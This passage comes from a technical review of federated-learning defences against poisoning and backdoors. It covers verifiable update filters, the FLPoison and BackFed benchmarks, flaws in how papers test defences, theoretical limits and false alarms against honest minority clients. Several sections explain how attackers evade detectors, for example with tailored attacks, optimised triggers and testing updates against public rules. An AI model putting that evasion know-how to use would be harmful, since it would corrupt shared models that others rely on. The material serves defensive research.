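$$(\bar w\cdot w_i)^2 \ge \tau^2\lVert\bar w\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar w\cdot w_i \ge 0$$

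Without the second part, an update pointing the opposite way could pass, because squaring removes the minus sign. The server then restores the original lengths and averages the updates it kept.

An optional step weights each client by $1/(1-c_i)$, where $c_i$ is its similarity. A similarity of 0.90 gives a weight of 10, and 0.99 gives 100. This reduces the influence of borderline clients, but it would also give more weight to a malicious client that stayed close to the average. The accuracy tests used a fixed threshold and equal weights, so they do not show whether weighting helps.

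Anyone with access to the published record can verify that the server included every submission in the calculation, applied the threshold correctly and averaged the right updates. The server can check that a client's commitments match its update, but not that the client trained honestly. Unless clients prove the length of their updates themselves, the defence also depends on the server not colluding with a client to accept an update scaled to the wrong length.

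The record does not show which clients the server rejected, or how many. This gives attackers less feedback, but it also prevents an honest hospital from finding out that the server excludes it in every round.

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested six attacks, none of which planted a backdoor, on three datasets with 10% to 40% of clients malicious. With their new filter, accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than with averaging and no attack. The drop was 2.8 points with the coordinate-wise median, 4.1 with Krum and 1.8 with FLAegis, an earlier filter that is impractical to prove. The new filter is about as accurate as the median and much easier to verify.

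On handwritten characters, the filter classified every client correctly under five of the six attacks. Under the sixth, which kept malicious updates close together, it classified 91% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious and 81% when 40% were. The 91% is only one percentage point more than a detector that flagged nobody would have scored.

The next table gives the estimated time for the basic version, from a cost calculator.

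| Clients | Weights | Creating the proofs | Checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 100 | 1 million | 147 s | 86 s |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1,803 s | 842 s |

Weighting would add about three seconds to proof creation for 100 clients. If clients also proved the length of their updates, each would need about 156 seconds for a model with a million weights. In the prototype, the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. Ten hospitals that train once a day could probably accept these proof times and sizes.

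### A valid update can still be harmful

A client's proof shows only that its update satisfies the chosen rule. Lycklama and colleagues tested what a malicious client can do when update length is limited to 1.5 times the median. In each round, one of the 30 or 40 clients was malicious. It tried to make the model misclassify ordinary 7s or green cars, but attack success stayed below 10%.

The results were different for rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style or aeroplanes in one airline's colours. Attack success reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. Honest clients have few such pictures, so their training does little to correct the error. Poisoned data alone could plant these backdoors, so even a proof that the client trained correctly would not rule them out. Lycklama and colleagues argue that a norm limit strict enough to stop these backdoors would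 also prevent the model from learning rare but genuine examples.

EIFFeL's rules must also be public, so a malicious client can test its update before sending it. The probe from Safe-FedLLM needs little more than a weighted sum and a threshold, so EIFFeL could probably check it without much overhead, but publishing the probe would show attackers exactly how it identifies malicious updates.

### Detectors that are too complex to run on hidden updates

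Many other detectors are too complex for these protocols. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that a calculation on hidden values cannot branch on those values, because the branch taken would reveal something about them. Even comparing two numbers must take as long as the worst case. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean need many such comparisons for every weight. FLAME and DeepSight use density-based clustering, and the geometric median repeats its calculation until it converges. FLDetector would also need clients' past updates, which the system would have to store in hidden form.

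General-purpose proof systems can express more complicated rules, but their proofs take much longer to create. For a simple limit on 8,192 weights, Lycklama and colleagues' specialised proof took a client 5.5 seconds to create, while a general-purpose system took 610 seconds. Clustering requires a far longer calculation than checking this limit.

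## How well detection works in independent tests, and what limits it

Most of the results so far come from the designers of each defence, who also chose the attacks, the datasets and the settings of the rival methods. Two benchmarks from 2025 test many defences under the same conditions, and their results are less encouraging.

### FLPoison: 17 defences under the same attacks

For the FLPoison benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested all 2,040 combinations of 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms and two levels of data heterogeneity. The training algorithms were FedSGD and one that works much like FedAvg. The data were either spread evenly across clients or divided unevenly, with α = 0.5. Every client took part in every round. Some runs had 24 malicious clients out of 50, and others had 4 out of 20.

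The table shows mean percentages for plain averaging and 11 of the defences. The accuracy columns cover eight model-poisoning attacks. The attack success columns cover seven data-poisoning attacks, mostly backdoors but also label flipping.

| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
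| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| SignGuard | 74.2 | 65.6 | 33.6 | 37.3 |
| Auror | 73.8 | 55.8 | 42.1 | 26.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| MultiKrum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 27.8 | 11.3 |
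| Bucketing, then Krum | 38.5 | 41.1 | 81.2 | 63.1 |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 across the defences, so model poisoning barely reduced FLTrust's accuracy. This was FLTrust's best case, because its reference data came from the same distribution as the clients' data. Backdoors on CIFAR-10 still succeeded against it 46.3% of the time. FLTrust's own paper reported 2%, but the only backdoor attack it tested relied on enlarged updates. FLAME is the most consistent defence across the four columns, though not the best in any of them.

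Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan did worse than plain averaging against model poisoning on MNIST, probably partly because there were so many attackers. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers and n is the total number of clients. This condition narrowly fails with 24 attackers among 50 clients, and Bulyan would need at least 99 clients to tolerate 24 attackers.

The averages also depend on which attacks worked. On CIFAR-10, random noise reduced accuracy to 50.3% and sign flipping reduced it to 54.2%, averaged over all defences. Small coordinated shifts, which are supposed to be much harder to stop, left it at 70.1%, almost the same as without an attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an attack strength setting that did not suit the dataset. A good CIFAR-10 score in this benchmark therefore mostly reflects resistance to crude attacks.

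Uneven data across clients weakened nearly every defence. Under FedSGD on MNIST, uneven data reduced accuracy against model poisoning from 94.4% to 55.0% with FLAME and from 95.1% to 66.1% with DnC, but only from 95.4% to 88.3% with FLTrust. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when data are uneven. They tested only one level of unevenness, α = 0.5, which Khan and colleagues treat as mild.

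Some detectors were also hard to run. FoolsGold and DeepSight produced errors on CIFAR-10 because their settings did not carry over. In a timing test with a small network, DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging, and DeepSight took 1.7 million times as long. DeepSight was so slow largely because it runs every client's model on 20,000 random inputs. Krum, Bulyan and both medians took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. Averaging a small network takes very little time, so these ratios would matter less where training is slow.

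### Why bucketing did so badly

Bucketing made Krum more accurate in the paper that introduced bucketing, but in FLPoison it lowered Krum's accuracy by about 20 points on both datasets. Three differences between the tests help explain the conflicting results.

One factor is the number of attackers. Zhang and colleagues specify the bucket size only in their code, but Karimireddy and colleagues used buckets of two in their main experiments. With buckets of that size and 24 malicious clients out of 50, about 18 of the 25 buckets would contain at least one attacker. With 4 out of 20, the attackers would land in four different buckets about 69% of the time. Krum would then have four bad inputs out of 10, but it needs at least 11 inputs to tolerate four bad ones. According to Karimireddy and colleagues' theory, bucketing should not be used with Krum at either proportion of attackers.

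The choice of rule matters too. FLPoison used only Krum after bucketing, and Krum was the weakest partner in the original experiments.

Many of the attacks also hurt bucketing more than copying an honest client does. In the main MNIST test in *Fixing by Mixing*, bucketing kept accuracy above 94% with all four rules when attackers copied an honest client, but accuracy was only 40% to 56% under small coordinated shifts. That paper proposes a rival method, but FLPoison's results show a similar pattern.

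These differences do not explain why bucketing reached only 48.4% accuracy under data poisoning on MNIST, compared with 88.4% for Krum alone and 89.6% for plain averaging. Most of those attacks aim to leave accuracy intact, so an unsuitable setting or a coding error may have contributed to the low accuracy. The 38.5% result is good evidence against using bucketing with Krum when there are many attackers, but weak evidence about bucketing in general.

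### BackFed: what the detectors catch

FLPoison reports how well the final models work but not which clients each defence removed. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measures both for six detectors. In its CIFAR-10 tests, 10% of the 100 clients were malicious, ten clients took part in each round, and α was 0.5. The attack began once the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, with malicious clients acting whenever the server happened to select them. The server had no clean data, so FLTrust was not tested.

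RFLBAT is another filter on client updates. Indicator adds an extra task to the shared model, using data unlike the clients' own, and checks how each client's training affects it. The A3FL and IBA attacks use triggers that the attacker has optimised against the current model. All values in the table are percentages. Precision and recall were measured with a fixed patch as the trigger, and only in rounds with at least one malicious client. The last column gives the share of clients flagged in rounds with no malicious clients.

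| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attack success, fixed patch | Attack success, A3FL | Attack success, IBA | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.2 | 96.9 | 100 | – |
| FLAME | 4.1 | 11.5 | 84.2 | 99.6 | 100 | 39.3 |
| DeepSight | 6.7 | 10.4 | 68.2 | 96.9 | 100 | 25.6 |
| RFLBAT | 26.3 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 93.8 | 100 | 7.7 |
| MultiKrum | 83.0 | 83.0 | 12.2 | 60.5 | 100 | 0 |
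| Indicator | 10.7 | 66.6 | 81.6 | 17.2 | 100 | 99.1 |
| FLDetector | 40.0 | 20.0 | 51.9 | 93.5 | 100 | 5 |

In rounds with an attacker, about 15% of the selected clients are malicious on average, so flagging clients at random would have the same precision. FLAME's precision was only 4.1%. Its figures imply that it rejected nearly half of the honest updates but only 11.5% of the malicious ones, which raised the malicious share from about 15% to 23%. The backdoor then worked more often than with no defence.

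MultiKrum scored far better than the other methods, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server does not have. It removes exactly that many updates, which is why its precision equals its recall and it has no false alarms.

FLDetector had 40% precision and 20% recall under all five attacks in the benchmark. The identical figures suggest that its decisions depended little on what the attackers did. Removing the same five clients in every run, two of them malicious, would give the same result. FLDetector also has little history by which to judge a client that is selected in only one round out of ten. In Dao and colleagues' results, the model trained with FLDetector had the highest accuracy of the six, at 74.1%. This does not support their claim that FLDetector harms the model by removing too many honest clients.

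Dao and colleagues also conclude that optimised triggers defeat all six detectors. This is true for IBA, but Indicator reduced A3FL's attack success to 17.2%. It did so by flagging almost every client, and its model had the lowest accuracy of the six, at 61.3%.

Better detection alone cannot stop IBA, because its trigger imitates natural features of the target class and worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. MultiKrum caught 82% of IBA's malicious updates, but the trigger still worked every time. Even if a server rejected every malicious update, the trigger would still often cause misclassifications, so a defence also has to make the model more robust or check its inputs.

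The detectors ranked so differently on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, that the CIFAR-10 results would have been a poor guide to choosing one. Against the fixed patch, DeepSight's recall rose from 10.4% on CIFAR-10 to 93.7% on FEMNIST, while MultiKrum's fell from 83.0% to 26.3%. FLDetector's precision fell to about 10.5%.

The two benchmarks also give different results for the distributed backdoor, in which each malicious client plants a fragment of the trigger. Zhang and colleagues rank it among the most powerful attacks in FLPoison. In BackFed it succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 without a defence, less than the fixed patch, and almost never on FEMNIST. All the attackers in FLPoison take part in every round, so their fragments reinforce one another, while BackFed selects clients at random, which breaks that coordination.

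Neither benchmark tests each defence against a new attack designed for it, so both probably overstate robustness. *Hammer and Anvil*, by Fenaux and colleagues, did test defences this way and found that two malicious clients out of 20 were enough to break FLAME when it was used alone.

### Six faults in how papers test defences

How researchers usually test defences may help explain why these results differ from those in the original papers. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers and identified six faults in how defences were tested.

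| Fault | How common | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| An easy dataset | About 30% use only MNIST | MNIST resists poisoning even with a weak defence |
| Similar data on every client | About 50% | Malicious updates stand out more |
| A slow training algorithm | About 40% use FedSGD | Attackers have more rounds in which to do harm |
| Only small groups of clients | 76% never test the cross-device setting | Hides costs, and the effect of clients that do not return |
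| Weak attacks | About 40% | Noise or flipped labels may do little damage anyway |
| Only overall accuracy | 96% | Hides clients for whom the model works badly |

Unlike most of the others, the slow algorithm, FedSGD, makes attacks look stronger. On MNIST, an attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. With FedAvg, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds and the same attack lowered that only to 96%, so switching algorithms limited the damage more than many defences do.

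Mistakes in attack papers can also make a defence look worse than it is. Dao and colleagues found that most attack code adds the trigger after the image has been normalised, although a real attacker can change only the original image. The published code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. Another attack's code included a copy of DeepSight with an error that made it much worse at detecting malicious updates.

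### Three defences tested again

Khan and colleagues then retested three defences while avoiding these faults. They tested the trimmed mean against an attack tailored to it, with 20% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by only one or two points on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, overall accuracy fell from 82% to 66%, and accuracy for most individual clients was below 66%.

FLDetector found every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging any honest ones, but it missed all the malicious clients on FEMNIST, which Khan and colleagues attribute to the wider spread of honest updates on that dataset. They also designed an attack using knowledge of the detector. In a test of this attack on MNIST with FedSGD and 20% of clients malicious, FLDetector missed every attacker and removed 45% of honest clients, which would raise the malicious share of the remaining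 clients to 31%.

FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack, restored accuracy on MNIST to within a point of the original 92%, but left it 11 points short on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. In one comparison using the same amount of communication, retraining from scratch with honest clients reached about 80%, while FedRecover reached 76%. Storing the updates FedRecover needs took about 200 GB for a small MNIST network.

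FedRecover also depends on a detector to identify the clients it should leave out, so it can look good with perfect detection but recover almost nothing with a realistic detector. When Khan and colleagues assumed that the detector missed 30% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 30% of honest ones, recovery on FEMNIST reached only 67%, compared with 66% after the attack.

### Why an honest outlier can look malicious

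An honest client with unusual data can look malicious, and better experiments would not change that. How much this limits training depends on a number G, where G² is an upper bound, over all possible models, on the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean (the quantity called ζ² earlier).

Training aims for a model where $\nabla F_H$, the gradient of the honest clients' average loss $F_H$, is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower limit on how close any algorithm can be sure to get. As *Fixing by Mixing* states it, with f malicious clients out of n, no algorithm can guarantee a final value of $\lVert\nabla F_H\rVert^2$ below the order of

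$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

With 10% of clients malicious and G = 2, this is on the order of 0.4, and doubling G raises it to 1.6. More rounds do not help. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule reaches, after T rounds,

$$\lVert\nabla F_H\rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(F_H(w_0)-F^*)}{T}$$

where L limits how fast the gradients can change, $w_0$ is the starting model and F* is the lowest possible loss. The second term shrinks as training goes on, but the first one stays. With a κ on the order of f/n, the first term matches the lower limit apart from a constant, so no cleverer detector could improve on it by much using the same information.

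The limit applies only to what an algorithm can guarantee in the worst case, so a particular attack may do far less harm. The proof also does not account for the information a server has if it holds representative clean data, which fits FLTrust's strong results on uneven data. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can reach an exact optimum if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data, because the honest clients' gradients then all shrink to zero at the same point.

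Inspecting the finished model has a different limit. Checking whether a neural network contains a backdoor is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it quickly and correctly for every network unless P = NP. Detectors instead look for particular signs, such as an unusually small patch that changes the prediction, and accept some errors. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling problems that are also NP-hard, because the hardest cases seldom arise by chance. But an attacker can try to create a hard case on purpose, so good average performance is less reassuring in backdoor detection than in scheduling.

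### Rare attackers and false alarms

When attackers are rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly honest clients. Suppose 10 of 10,000 clients are malicious, and a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It catches 9 attackers but also flags about 500 of the 9,990 honest clients, so its precision is 9 out of 509, or 1.8%.

With 2,000 malicious clients out of 10,000, the same detector would have a precision of 82%. Most experiments use a similar share of malicious clients, so their precision figures are a poor guide to precision in a system with few attackers. With only 10 attackers, the detector would need a false-positive rate below 0.1% to reach even 50% precision.

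The filter is still useful despite its low precision. It reduces the number of attackers from 10 to 1 and keeps 95% of honest clients, so the malicious share falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. If the server only leaves flagged updates out of one round, and different honest clients are wrongly flagged each time, the exclusions do little harm to the model. Banning flagged clients or reporting them as attackers would be unjustified, since 98% of them are honest.

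A server could wait for several flags before acting. If mistakes were independent from round to round, requiring three flags in three rounds would catch about 7 of the 10 attackers and wrongly flag only one or two honest clients, for a precision of about 85%. They rarely are, because an honest client with unusual data looks unusual in every round. Many phones also take part only once, so the server can't collect several flags on them.

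### The cost to honest minorities

A detector with a 5% false-positive rate might flag each honest client occasionally, or it might always flag the same 5%, such as everyone who types in a minority language. The model's overall accuracy would barely reveal the difference, because if accuracy for that 5% fell from 80% to 40%, the overall figure would drop by only two points.

This kind of harm has already appeared in experiments, where robust rules ignored rare classes and FedMAST repeatedly rejected the same few honest clients.

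Khan and colleagues show that overall accuracy, the usual measure, can hide such losses. They kept all 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class but only 500 from each of the others, then attacked the trimmed mean. Accuracy averaged across the ten classes was only 27%, but overall accuracy was 48%. This was higher than the 43% under the same attack on balanced data, which made the defence seem more effective.

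Excluding a client can also make it more likely to be excluded again. If the server leaves out a children's hospital, the model learns less about children, so the hospital's next update has larger errors to correct and may look even more unusual. If the same clients take part repeatedly, the server can count how often it rejects each one and the operator can investigate repeated rejections, which is feasible for ten hospitals. When the clients are phones, or when secure aggregation hides individual updates, the operator may never find out which clients are being excluded.

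### Do real systems face enough attackers?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argues that much of this research addresses an unrealistic threat. According to Khan and colleagues' summary, the paper holds that taking over a large share of the devices in a production system would cost too much, and that simple defences that add little overhead make federated learning highly robust against a realistic number of attackers.

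The argument is strongest for untargeted attacks on systems with many clients. Khan and colleagues' experiment with about 300,000 Stack Overflow users supports it, since a small share of attackers did no harm even to plain averaging. But the two papers share authors, so this is not independent confirmation. The 2022 study itself found some damage to plain averaging on other datasets when attackers made up 0.01% of clients. In a population of 300,000, that is 30 devices, which one person could own.

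Zhang and colleagues object that the 2022 study covers only small numbers of malicious clients and leaves the effect of larger groups unclear. Larger groups matter if an attacker doesn't have to break into devices one at a time. Fake clients may cost almost nothing where the server does not verify identities, and a compromised app update could reach many real phones at once. By contrast, Dao and colleagues make 10% of clients malicious even on a dataset of tweets from 660,120 users, or about 66,000 clients.

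The argument is weaker for backdoors, which can succeed with little influence over the average. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, one malicious client among 30 or 40 per round planted a backdoor for rare inputs despite a limit on update length. But that client took part in every round. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 at random each round, only about 5% of rounds include an attacker, and training on honest clients' updates has time to undo the damage between attacks.

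If production systems have very few attackers, that also weakens the case for detectors that exclude clients. Nearly all the clients they flag would be honest, and an attacker would usually be alone in a round, so methods such as FoolsGold, which look for groups of similar updates, would have no group to find. Norm clipping seems a better default in such systems because it does not have to identify malicious clients. This reasoning does not apply to a federation of ten hospitals or banks, where one malicious member is 10% of the clients.
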